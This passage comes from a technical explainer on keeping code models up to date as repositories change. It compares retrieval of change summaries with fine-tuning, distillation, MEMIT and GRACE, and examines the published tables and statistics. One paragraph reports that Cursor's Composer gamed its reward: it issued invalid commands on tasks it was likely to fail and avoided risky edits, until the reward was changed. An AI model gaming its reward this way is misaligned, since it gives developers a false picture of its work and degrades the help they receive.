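| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% |

Most of the gain on the new facts came from the generated sentences, since fine-tuning on them did as well as distillation. However, distillation did less damage elsewhere. GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, wrote the sentences. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that it added information missing from the definition, which would explain how both methods beat the prompt. When GPT-Neo wrote the sentences itself, distillation scored 61.8%.

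In more recent versions, the student writes its own answers during training, and the teacher, which has extra information in its prompt, corrects them. The training text therefore stays close to what the student already produces. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that a model taught this way learned new skills and knowledge better than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a related method on programming problems. The method taught the student more and harmed its other abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers.

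Distillation can't correct a poor change summary. If the summary omits the `format` argument, the teacher will probably write the old call, and the student will learn to do the same.

### Editing the weights directly

Model editing is meant to change individual facts without general training. One well-known method, MEMIT, represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris, and treats certain layers of the network as a store that links subjects to facts about them. To change a fact, it calculates an adjustment to the weights in several of those layers so that the subject leads to a different object. It can insert up to 10,000 facts at once.

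GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a table, called a codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry contains the internal state produced by a particular input and a replacement for it. If a later input produces a state close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

The three-part format can record a function's signature but not the many ways to call it. An edit could link `send_report` to the statement that its second argument is `format`. But a developer needs working calls, and those vary with the program. One may pass `"pdf"`, another a variable called `choice`, and the import line has to change in both. Many programs can also solve the same problem, so there is no single object to store. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) therefore defines an edit as a piece of unfinished code and the function call that should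 complete it. The edited model must also complete rewritten versions of that code correctly and complete unrelated code as it did before. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) tested existing methods against similar requirements and found none that met all of them. It concluded that knowledge of code is harder to edit than ordinary facts.

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested this by running the code. They invented changes to 140 Python functions so that no model could have learned them in pretraining. One kind of change added a required argument, as in `send_report`. They applied seven methods to three open-weight coding models with about 7 billion weights each, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed its tests. The models had solved all of the problems before editing. The table gives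 the range across the three models for three of the methods:

| Method | One edit: problems with the changed function | One edit: other problems | Many edits: problems with changed functions | Many edits: other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited fine-tuning (FT-L) | 63–68% | 80–92% | 26–42% | 33–40% |
| GRACE | 64–69% | 83–93% | 52–58% | 81–95% |
| MEMIT | 23–58% | 28–81% | 0% | 0% |

A single MEMIT edit made the models worse at unrelated problems, and after many edits they solved no problems. Some other methods left models producing only repeated fragments such as "defdefdef".

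Even the better scores overstate how much the models learned, because a program can pass its tests without using the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues checked for this on problems where the unedited model had used the function. CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41% of them, but used the new version of the function in only 13%. On a separate set of problems that required the changed function, no model scored above 20% with any method. GRACE's stability may partly reflect how rarely its stored entries apply to new code.

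### Training against the old answer

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of the old one. Wolf and colleagues designed a method that does both and also includes replay. They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights.

The questions were based on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in 12 popular Python repositories and the code changes that fixed them. For each changed file, a language model wrote three kinds of question. After a check removed those that the code did not support, 255,295 questions remained: 40,967 about changed behaviour, each with its new and old answers; 40,976 about unchanged behaviour in the same files; and 173,352 about closely related code whose answers had not changed.

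The researchers used version numbers to divide each repository's history into ten slices. They first trained the model on answers that were correct at the start, then updated it one slice at a time. Each update minimised a loss with three parts:

```
L = λ_DPO · L_DPO  +  λ_SFT · L_SFT  +  λ_Ret · L_Ret
```

The λ values set how much each part counts. In their standard forms, the parts are:

```
L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π(new) / π_ref(new)) − log(π(old) / π_ref(old)) ] )
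L_SFT = −log π(new)
L_Ret = −log π(retained)
```

Here, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference affects the model.

The first part, L_DPO, comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that usually teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Here the preferred answer is the current one. This loss falls when `send_report(user, format)` becomes more likely relative to `send_report(user)` than it was in the reference copy. But it compares only the two answers, so it can also fall when both become less likely, if the old one drops further. The second part, L_SFT, prevents that by directly raising the probability of the new answer. The third, L_Ret, is replay, which does the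 same for a sample of answers that are still correct, such as the error for a user without an email address.

The researchers then removed parts of the loss to measure what each contributed. For changed knowledge, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the current code and did not repeat the old answer.

| Training | Changed knowledge | Retained knowledge | Closely related, unchanged | Average |
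|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers only | 71.0% | 28.4% | 30.5% | 43.3% |
| With a preference against the old answer | 95.4% | 27.7% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| With the preference and replay | 85.0% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 64.8% |

The preference greatly improved answers about changed code but did not improve the others. Replay lowered the score on changed knowledge by about 10 points and raised the score on retained knowledge by about 36. That is a good trade for a repository where most code stays the same. Still, the model trained with the full method answered more than a third of the retained questions incorrectly, including more than half of those about closely related code.

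Not all of those errors come from forgetting. In a smaller test on three slices, GPT-OSS-20B without any fine-tuning correctly answered only 38.7% of the retained questions and 33.9% of the closely related ones. Many of the facts were probably never in its weights.

The retention score may also overstate how well the method works. Wolf and colleagues drew the training and test questions from the same code changes to measure how well the model maintained what it had learned, so the score doesn't show how well replay protects facts left out of the replay. The 46.1% score on the closely related questions is the better guide to that, because the updates never trained on them. A language model graded all the answers and agreed with people's final judgements on 90.25% of a sample of 400.

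The smaller test also included MEMIT and GRACE:

| Method | Changed | Retained | Closely related | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.1% | 38.7% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| MEMIT | 33.3% | 35.8% | 36.7% | 35.3% |
| GRACE | 24.6% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Wolf and colleagues' method | 72.6% | 66.4% | 38.7% | 59.2% |

GRACE did best on closely related code but answered fewer questions about changed code than the model with no update. Wolf and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and neither editing method was designed for such models. Their own method raised the overall score of a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 38.3% to 67.9%.

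The full method took 2.76 hours of training and 3.50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for all ten slices, or about 17 minutes per slice. The researchers compared it with two simpler schedules that trained only on new answers:

| Schedule | Overall accuracy | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once, after the last slice | 44.2% | 1.07 hours | 1.28 kWh |
| Start again at every slice, with all new answers so far | 43.0% | 6.99 hours | 7.30 kWh |
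| Update at every slice with the full method | 64.8% | 2.76 hours | 3.50 kWh |

These figures cover training only, and a team would also have to pay for a language model to write and check the questions. Neither of the simpler schedules used the preference or replay, so the comparison can't show that updating in steps beats retraining from the start with the same loss. In the first table, training on new answers alone scored 43.3%, about the same as both simpler schedules, which suggests that the improvement came from the loss rather than the timing.

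Wolf and colleagues argue that retrieval can miss evidence and leaves the old knowledge in the weights, but they didn't test a frozen model with retrieved changes in its prompt on their questions. That is the most important comparison for choosing between training and prompt updating. Their 85.0% on changed knowledge is strong evidence that their loss works better than simpler fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning beats retrieval.

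### Tracing, undoing and restricting an update

Suppose the updated model wrongly tells a developer to write `send_report(user, style)`. With prompt updating, the team can check whether the summary in the prompt contained the mistake. With fine-tuning, thousands of examples adjusted the model's weights together, and the weights don't record which example caused the mistake. The team can search its training data for `style`, but the cause may be a similar function that took an argument of that name.

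Undoing a change is also harder with fine-tuning. If a team that retrieves summaries decides on Friday to restore Monday's version of `send_report`, it can delete Tuesday's summary from the collection. A team that fine-tunes every day could go back to Monday's saved adapter, but it would then have to repeat Wednesday's and Thursday's updates. It could instead keep training the current adapter with Wolf and colleagues' loss, using the restored answer as the new one and Tuesday's as the old one, but another round of training carries its own risk of forgetting.

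Research on machine unlearning aims to remove selected data or behaviour from a model, often for privacy. According to Wolf and colleagues, it treats the information as something to delete, whereas a repository update must suppress one old answer and keep the valid facts around it. They also cite evidence that repeated model edits can weaken earlier ones. GRACE edits should be easier to reverse, since a program can delete an entry from GRACE's codebook without changing the weights.

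A shared model also gives every user access to whatever it learned in training. If only the payments team may read a certain repository, a retriever can check a user's permissions before adding a summary of that repository's changes to the prompt. A fine-tuned model has no such check for individual facts. Its developers could train a separate adapter for each group of users, but they would then have more adapters to update, test and store.

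### Products that update their weights every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has documented two models whose weights it updates more than once a day. The first is Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how the company releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next version on the results. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

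The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions with a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

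By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar process for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It releases the new version only if it finds no significant decline in a set of tests.

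Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

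Cursor has shown that a company with enough users can retrain, test and release a model several times a day. But its rewards train the model on when to make a suggestion and what kind of edit users keep, rather than on specific code changes, such as a new function argument. The models may learn some recent facts from the code in users' sessions, but neither post measures this. Composer can still find those facts by opening the current file, as any coding agent can.

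## Which method did better on the same four code repositories?

Sharma and colleagues compared prompt updating with incremental fine-tuning on four Python repositories, and neither method did better on all four. For pandas and Poetry, prompt updating did better on changed code and fine-tuning did better on unchanged code, so the choice for those two depends on how often developers ask about each kind of code. Wolf and colleagues did not test prompt updating.

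The four repositories are Flask and pandas, which appeared earlier; SQLAlchemy, a library for working with databases; and Poetry, a tool that manages the libraries a Python project uses. For each one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on an older snapshot and then tried to update it to match a later one. The snapshots were about 10 commits apart in the main Flask test, 10 to 40 for SQLAlchemy, 15 to 40 for pandas and 100 for Poetry.

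Sharma and colleagues do not name their model, but it was probably small. Several of the same researchers had worked on this task a month earlier in *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Yanuganti, Puri and colleagues, 2025). There they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and had a Qwen model write the questions and answers. The prompt in Sharma and colleagues' paper includes the command that turns off reasoning in Qwen3 models.

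The starting models were also weak at the task, correctly answering only 42% to 54% of the questions about unchanged code before any update. Yanuganti and colleagues had reached 89% for questions about Flask, using the snapshot they had trained on.

### How the scoring works

The correct answer to each question is the smallest set of files that a developer would need to open. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model names that set and nothing else. Recall gives credit for partly correct answers:

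```
recall = correct files that the model named / all correct files
```

Both totals run over the whole test, so a question with three correct files counts three times as much as a question with one.

Before comparing the lists, the scorer uses the alias map to update renamed paths and drop deleted files. It then removes any path that doesn't exist in the current snapshot.

Suppose the correct files for a question are `notify/mail.py` and `notify/render.py`. Developers have moved `mail.py` to `notify/mail.py` and deleted `old_mail.py`, and the repository also contains a `README.md`. Four possible answers would score as follows:

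| Model's answer | After the alias map | Exact match | Correct files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mail.py`, `notify/render.py` | `notify/mail.py`, `notify/render.py` | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| `mail.py` | `notify/mail.py` | No | 1 of 2 |
| `mail.py`, `notify/render.py`, `README.md` | `notify/mail.py`, `notify/render.py`, `README.md` | No | 2 of 2 |
| `mail.py`, `notify/render.py`, `old_mail.py` | `notify/mail.py`, `notify/render.py` | Yes | 2 of 2 |

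Over these four answers, exact match is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and recall is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

In the third answer, `README.md` is unnecessary but exists, so it stays in the list and prevents an exact match. In their worked example, Sharma and colleagues drop a `README.md` at this point and give full marks, which contradicts their stated rules. The Flask results suggest that the actual scorer followed the rules. In one test with 24 questions, the model found 21 of the 24 correct files but had only 19 exact matches, so two answers must have contained extra files.

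The fourth answer shows a gap in the scoring rules. A model can keep naming deleted files without lowering its score.

### Flask: a small lead for the best fine-tuning run

The researchers tested three fine-tuning mixes on Flask, each with 96 new examples and a different number of old ones for replay. They also tried prompt updating with raw diffs and with English summaries. The mixed test has 24 questions about changed code and 24 about unchanged code. The table gives exact match:

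| Method | Mixed (48 questions) | Changed code (24) | Unchanged code (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 54.2% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Prompt updating, raw diffs | 66.7% | 87.5% | Not reported |
| Prompt updating, summaries | 62.5% | 79.2% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 96 old | 27.1% | 29.2% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 144 old | 64.6% | 83.3% | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 192 old | 75.0% | 95.8% | 47.9% |

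The best fine-tuning mix led on both tests where prompt updating has a score, but only by a few questions. On the mixed test it answered 36 questions correctly, compared with 32 for raw diffs. All the methods were given the same questions, so only those that one method got right and the other got wrong help to compare them. The evidence for fine-tuning is strongest if it got the same 32 right and four more. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that four such questions would all favour the same method is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, which is too high to rule out luck. The lead over summaries is six questions, for which the same best-case calculation gives about 3%.

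On the changed-code test, which is even smaller, fine-tuning got 23 of 24 right and raw diffs got 21. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for tests this small because the usual formula gives error ranges that are too narrow. The Wilson interval runs from 80% to 99% for fine-tuning and from 69% to 96% for raw diffs.

Sharma and colleagues warn against reading too much into single differences on this test. They suggest using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test questions many times. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also unreliable on small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using them for tests with fewer than 100 items.

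The 75% is also the best score among three mixes compared on the test itself. A mix can do well on a particular test by luck, so reporting the best score tends to overstate how well that mix would do on new questions. The usual remedy is to choose the mix on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Fine-tuning on the mix with equal numbers of new and old examples cut the model's score on unchanged code from 47.9% to 12.5%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to the balance of the mix, but they also trained models with equal numbers of new and old examples on Flask and pandas, and none of those had a similar drop. They give one score per mix, so the drop may have come from a single bad training run. Yanuganti and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was sensitive to the choice of examples. Their exact-match score on Flask rose from 37% to 66% when they left out one type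 of generated question.

The mixed test provides an estimate of the missing scores for prompt updating on unchanged code. If its 24 changed-code questions are the same as those in the separate test, subtracting the scores on that test gives the scores on the 24 unchanged-code questions. The model without an update and the best fine-tuned model each got 13 of these right, while both kinds of prompt updating got 11. A drop of two questions means little by itself, but the same drop appears on a larger scale at the longer gaps.

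### SQLAlchemy and pandas: what happens over a longer gap

On Flask, raw diffs did slightly better than summaries on exact match. There were only about 10 commits, so the diffs were short and contained mostly changes in behaviour. On SQLAlchemy, summaries overtook raw diffs as the gap grew, probably because longer diffs contain more cosmetic edits. Fine-tuning generally beat both on mixed questions and retained more on unchanged code.

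Prompt updating had its largest advantage over fine-tuning in the pandas experiments. For fine-tuning, the table below shows the run with the best changed-code score at each gap, with ties broken by the score on unchanged code. It also includes Poetry for comparison.

| Repository and gap | Method | Changed code | Unchanged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, 15 commits | No update | 30.2% | 42.0% |
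| | Fine-tuning | 29.2% | 34.5% |
| | Prompt updating | 83.0% | 31.0% |
| pandas, 30 commits | Fine-tuning | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| | Prompt updating | 86.4% | 26.0% |
| pandas, 40 commits | Fine-tuning | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| | Prompt updating | 79.8% | 21.0% |
| Poetry, 100 commits | No update | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| | Fine-tuning | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| | Prompt updating | 42.0% | 34.0% |

The difference is too large to be luck. At 40 commits, the scores on changed code correspond to about 87 and 38 correct answers out of 109. The choice of runs also favoured fine-tuning, because the researchers tried many settings and used the test scores to pick the best. For their charts, they picked the best run separately for changed and unchanged code. At 15 commits, the run with the best score on unchanged code (39.5%) got only 24.0% on changed code, so no single model had both scores in the charts.

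At this gap, all 12 fine-tuned models scored below the original model on both changed and unchanged code, whether or not their training included replay of old examples. Fine-tuning did better on changed code at the longer gaps, but no setting came close to prompt updating.

Averaging the two columns of Sharma and colleagues' pandas scores gives prompt updating 57%, 56% and 50% at the three gaps, compared with 32%, 34% and 36% for fine-tuning. For an even mix of questions, these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning gives the best trade-off on mixed questions in pandas.

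Prompt updating's lead may come partly from how the test questions were written. If the researchers had a model write them from change summaries, as they did for some of the training examples, the retriever was searching for the same text each question was based on, and that text came with the path of the changed file. For `send_report`, such a question might be "Where do I set the `format` of a report email?" A developer who had only a user's complaint to go on might ask "Why do reports arrive as PDFs now?", which shares fewer words with the summary. Fine-tuning could also benefit from training on similar questions, but the fine-tuned model doesn't have the summary in its prompt during the test.

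In a study of a university chatbot, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions that a language model had written from the university's documents with 322 questions from students. The retriever placed the right document in its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions, even after excluding the 49% that no single document could answer. The students' questions were also much shorter, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7.

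The ranking of search methods also changed, because combining keyword and meaning-based search worked best on the generated questions but had no advantage on the students' questions. Searching a university's web pages is a different task from finding code, so these figures can't be used to correct the pandas scores. They suggest, though, that prompt updating would score below 80% if developers wrote the questions.

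### Poetry: renamed files and old names

Poetry's 100 commits contained many renames and deletions, along with small edits to comments and type labels. Prompt updating led by only 6 questions out of 100 on changed code, a gap that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning's lead of 19 questions on unchanged code is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

The best fine-tuned model for Poetry was trained on 300 new examples and no old ones. The score on unchanged code fell from 53% to 46% with two old examples per new one, and to 39% with three or four, even though old examples should have protected the model's existing knowledge. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the old examples overwhelmed the new ones. That could explain a lower score on changed code, but not the drop on unchanged code.

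The amount of training is another possible cause, because the mixes with more old examples also had more passes over the data. The model with four old examples per new one processed about 2,100 examples, counting repeats, whereas the model without old examples processed about 240. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of replay from that of longer training.

To find out whether fine-tuning had taught the model new file names, the researchers wrote 100 questions whose correct files had all been renamed or deleted. They scored the best fine-tuned model's answers without the alias map. The model gave an old name in 78 cases and a new name in none. The other 22 answers matched neither.

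This happened because the training data left out renamed files, so it didn't teach the model the new names. The alias map easily corrects the mistake, but the fine-tuned model's scores depend on that correction. In the ordinary test on unchanged code in Poetry, the map replaced an old path in 36 of the model's 100 answers. A team that deployed the model without the map would get worse results than those in the table.

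Training did not stop the model from naming deleted files either. On the changed-code questions, the original model and all four fine-tuned versions each named a deleted file in 10 of 100 answers. Since the scorer removes deleted files, naming fewer of them would not necessarily have raised the score.

The researchers ran the old-name test only on the fine-tuned model. Prompt updating might have done better on it, because a summary can state the new path.

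### Is a full refresh better than an incremental update?

Sharma and colleagues describe a full refresh as the upper limit for accuracy on new code. Their main evidence is a second Flask experiment, which used two snapshots 100 commits apart. They took a model trained on the older snapshot, updated it in several ways, and compared the results with a model trained from scratch on the newer snapshot. They tested the models on older questions, drawn from the older snapshot, and newer questions, drawn from the changes since then.

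| Training | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older snapshot only | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| Incremental, new examples only | 56.1% | 52.3% |
| Incremental, one old example per new one | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Incremental, two old examples per new one | 56.1% | 43.1% |
| Incremental, three old examples per new one | 53.7% | 47.7% |
| Full refresh | 57.3% | 57.8% |

The full refresh scored 5.5 points higher on the newer questions than the best incremental update, but the two models may not have answered the same questions, because the incremental score corresponds to 34 correct answers out of 65 and the full refresh score fits 41 out of 71. Even if the questions were identical, the gap could easily be chance with tests this small.

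The Poetry results do not support treating the full refresh as a ceiling. It scored 35% on changed code and 50% on unchanged code, slightly below the incremental update on both. Prompt updating beat the full refresh by seven points on changed code. The refreshed model was also a small model fine-tuned on generated questions, so its score measures how well that training worked rather than the highest accuracy possible.

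The Flask experiment also shows that extra training can do harm. When the researchers trained the refreshed model further on the same 100 commits, its score on the newer questions fell from 57.8% to between 47.9% and 52.3%, while its scores on the older questions rose by one to two points. A team that automates incremental updates should therefore check that the starting model hasn't already learned the changes.

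The type of training example mattered as much as the choice between a refresh and an incremental update. Sharma and colleagues compared examples written from change summaries with examples written from whole files. These are the results without replay:

| Repository | Examples written from | Changed code | Unchanged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | Change summaries | 52.3% | 54.3% |
| | Whole files | 64.3% | 51.4% |
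| Poetry | Change summaries | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| | Whole files | 30.0% | 54.0% |

On changed code, whole files did better for Flask, where most changes were behavioural, and summaries did better for Poetry, which had many renames and deletions. Sharma and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing examples, but the rule is based on only one repository of each kind.

The training examples may account for only part of the difference between the two methods. The whole-file results for Poetry include prompt updating, which involves no training, so its scores should not depend on the training examples. Yet it scored 36% on changed code and 27% on unchanged code, instead of 42% and 34%, so the test questions or the text in the prompt must have differed as well.

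### Why did prompt updating do worse on unchanged code?

With change summaries in the prompt, accuracy on unchanged code fell from 42% to 31% in pandas at the shortest gap and from 54% to 34% in Poetry. Sharma and colleagues recommend prompt updating partly because it leaves the weights unchanged and so carries no risk of forgetting. Removing the summaries would restore the original behaviour, but developers get worse answers on unchanged code while the summaries are in place.

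Other researchers have found this effect on different tasks. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on science questions that require several steps. Some models answered questions correctly from memory but got the same ones wrong after retrieving documents. The study calls this parametric memory suppression. It suggests that some models learn to prioritize the prompt over their stored knowledge, so they try to fit their answers to irrelevant text. Other models rarely made this mistake.

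The design of Sharma and colleagues' prompt probably made the effect stronger. The retriever selects a handful of summaries for every question, even questions unrelated to recent changes. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should favor the summaries over its memory where the two conflict, and return an empty list when it isn't confident. A model given several unrelated summaries might choose a file from one of them, or it might lose confidence in a correct answer and return nothing. Counting each kind of wrong answer would show which happened more often. Better filtering would help with the first problem, and different instructions might be enough for the second.

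### How many questions must be about changed code?

Since each method was better on one kind of question in pandas and Poetry, the overall winner depends on the mix. Let *s* be the share of questions about changed code. Let *P* stand for the accuracy of prompt updating and *F* for that of fine-tuning. The two methods tie when their overall accuracies are equal:

```
s × P_new + (1 − s) × P_old  =  s × F_new + (1 − s) × F_old
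```

Moving the terms with *s* to one side gives:

```
s = (F_old − P_old) / [ (F_old − P_old) + (P_new − F_new) ]
```

The top of the fraction is fine-tuning's lead on unchanged code. The bottom adds prompt updating's lead on changed code. For pandas at 40 commits and for Poetry, the results are:

```
pandas:  (0.365 − 0.210) / [ (0.365 − 0.210) + (0.798 − 0.349) ]  =  0.155 / 0.604  ≈  26%
Poetry:  (0.53 − 0.34)   / [ (0.53 − 0.34)   + (0.42 − 0.36)   ]  =  0.19 / 0.25    =   76%
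```

In pandas, prompt updating gives more correct answers overall than fine-tuning if more than about a quarter of questions concern changed code. In Poetry, that share must exceed three quarters. At the shorter pandas gaps, the two methods tie when 6% of questions concern changed code for 15 commits, and 14% for 30. The tie point rises with the gap mainly because prompt updating loses more accuracy on unchanged code. If the estimate from the mixed test is right, Flask has no tie point, because the best fine-tuned model was at least slightly ahead on both kinds of question.

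The Poetry figure is very uncertain because prompt updating led by only six questions on changed code. If it had answered three more correctly, the tie would move to 68%, and with three fewer, to 86%. The pandas figure depends more on whether the test questions were realistic. If prompt updating scored 30 points lower on developers' own questions and fine-tuning's score stayed the same, the tie at 40 commits would rise from 26% to about 51%.

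The share of questions about changed code can differ from the share of files that changed, because people ask about some subjects far more than others. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, three documents accounted for 44% of the students' questions that had an answer in the collection. Developers may similarly ask most often about the code their team is working on, which is also the code that changes. A team can estimate its own share of questions about changed code by sampling real questions, finding the files that answer them and checking in Git which of those files have changed since the model was trained.

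### Using summaries only when they are relevant

The tie calculation assumes that every prompt contains summaries. If the system could leave them out when a question is about unchanged code, the model would answer those questions as well as it did before the update. In Poetry, with a filter that did this perfectly, prompt updating would score 42% on changed code and 54% on unchanged code, compared with 36% and 53% for fine-tuning. It would then do better than fine-tuning for any mix of questions.

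Even an imperfect filter would help. Suppose it makes the right decision for 80% of questions of each kind, and that its mistakes are unrelated to how difficult a question is. The accuracy for Poetry would be:

```
changed code:    0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.30  =  39.6%
unchanged code:  0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.34  =  50.0%
```

The tie would fall from 76% to about 45%. These are calculations from the published scores, not the results of a test. Sharma and colleagues suggest a more selective retriever as future work.

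Experiments on related problems suggest that filtering can work. In *RepoShapley*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete missing code using pieces retrieved from other files. StarCoder-Base-7B, an open-weight coding model, matched the missing lines exactly 58.3% of the time when the top ten pieces were always added, and 65.8% of the time when it chose which pieces to keep. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right pieces rather than from deciding whether to retrieve anything. When a smaller model skipped the decision about whether to retrieve, its accuracy stayed at about 61%, but the time per request rose from 1.05 to 1.46 seconds. This method involves fine-tuning the model to filter, although a team wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the training after every code change.

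*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) tested a decision closer to the one needed for Poetry. Its system stores the content of documents in separate adapters and retrieves one for each question. Irrelevant adapters interfered with the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but a gate that switched the retrieved adapter on or off removed most of the interference. Gating change summaries would be harder, because questions about changed and unchanged code in the same repository can look very similar. For example, the model needs Tuesday's summary to answer "How do I call `send_report`?" but not to answer "How do I call `send_alert`?"

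## Do comparisons on library functions and on facts give the same answer?

Sharma and colleagues' models only had to name files. Comparisons in which models write code or answer questions about recent events give conflicting results on whether prompting or fine-tuning works better, even for models of similar size. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the training material. When both methods use the same text, prompting usually works better, but fine-tuning can do better when its examples resemble the test questions.

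### Invented changes to library functions

In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 Python functions, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. One change gave NumPy's sorting function `argsort` a `reverse` option. GPT-4 also wrote 670 programming tasks that call for the new features. A program counted as correct only if it passed the task's tests with the new version of the function and failed at least one with the old version, so a model couldn't get credit by working around the change.

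The researchers applied one change at a time. They put the function's new documentation in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on that documentation, or fine-tuned it on worked uses, meaning tasks paired with programs that use the change. For the worked uses, they trained the model on two tasks about the change and two about an unrelated change, then tested it on a new task about the first change. The table gives the share of tasks solved within five tries. The first three models have about 7 billion weights each.

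| Model | No update | Documentation in the prompt | Training on documentation | Training on worked uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| DS-Coder-v1 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% | 44.0% |
| DS-Coder-v1.5 | 6.4% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 57.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6% | 71.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on the documentation made almost no difference, while putting the same text in the prompt helped all five models. Training on worked examples helped the small models much more, but the prompt never contained worked examples, so this doesn't show that training beats prompting when both use equally good material.

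They would probably have helped there too. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks that needed real library functions, either new or recently changed. The model solved 43.0% of the tasks with the function's name and signature in the prompt, 67.2% with usage examples and 69.5% with both. With only a plain-English explanation of how the function works, it solved 3.2%. For functions whose signature had changed, as with `send_report`, adding the signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%. This supports copying the new signature into a change summary, ideally with an example call.

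Training on worked uses mainly taught the models to choose the new feature. If every program that passed its tests had counted, even those that ignored the change, DS-Coder-v1.5 would have scored 64.3% without an update, 70.7% with documentation in the prompt and 61.3% after training on worked uses. The training didn't help it solve more tasks, but far more of its solutions used the change. Some of this was a general habit of using changes, since in a smaller test, training only on tasks about other changes raised its score from about 4% to 21%, roughly as much as the documentation did. Using the change is essential for `send_report` but matters less for an optional feature like `reverse`.

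The training also damaged general coding ability in two of the three models. On part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems unrelated to the changes, DS-Coder-v1.5's success on the first try fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 39.8% to 17.0%. DS-Coder-v1's rose from 49.3% to 52.5%, and the researchers left the reason for future work. Lowering the learning rate did not solve the problem for DS-Coder-v1.5, because even a rate of 0.000001 hurt its HumanEval score, while training needed a rate above 0.0001 to beat the prompt. Reinforcement learning may do less damage, since Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReCode* that it harmed general coding less than supervised fine-tuning did.

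Documentation in the prompt helped the stronger models far more, adding 51 points for GPT-4 and 68 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 3 to 16 for the small models. Claude's 71.9% was also well above the best fine-tuned score, but the researchers didn't fine-tune either of the stronger models, and training might also have helped them more than it helped the small ones. Both are now old, so these results probably understate what a current model can do with an update in its prompt.

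### Why does practice teach more than a description?

Training on a description and training on a worked use raise the probability of different text. For the change to `send_report`, the two kinds of example might look like this:

```
Description   send_report(user, format) emails a report.
              The format argument is required.

Worked use    Task:    Email Ana her report as a PDF.
              Answer:  send_report(ana, "pdf")
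```

Training on the first example makes the model more likely to continue documentation with the right words. But a developer's request doesn't look like documentation, and nothing in the example connects a request for an emailed report to the new argument. The model could learn to recite the description perfectly and still write `send_report(ana)`. The worked use trains it to produce the new call in response to a request, which is what it will have to do later.

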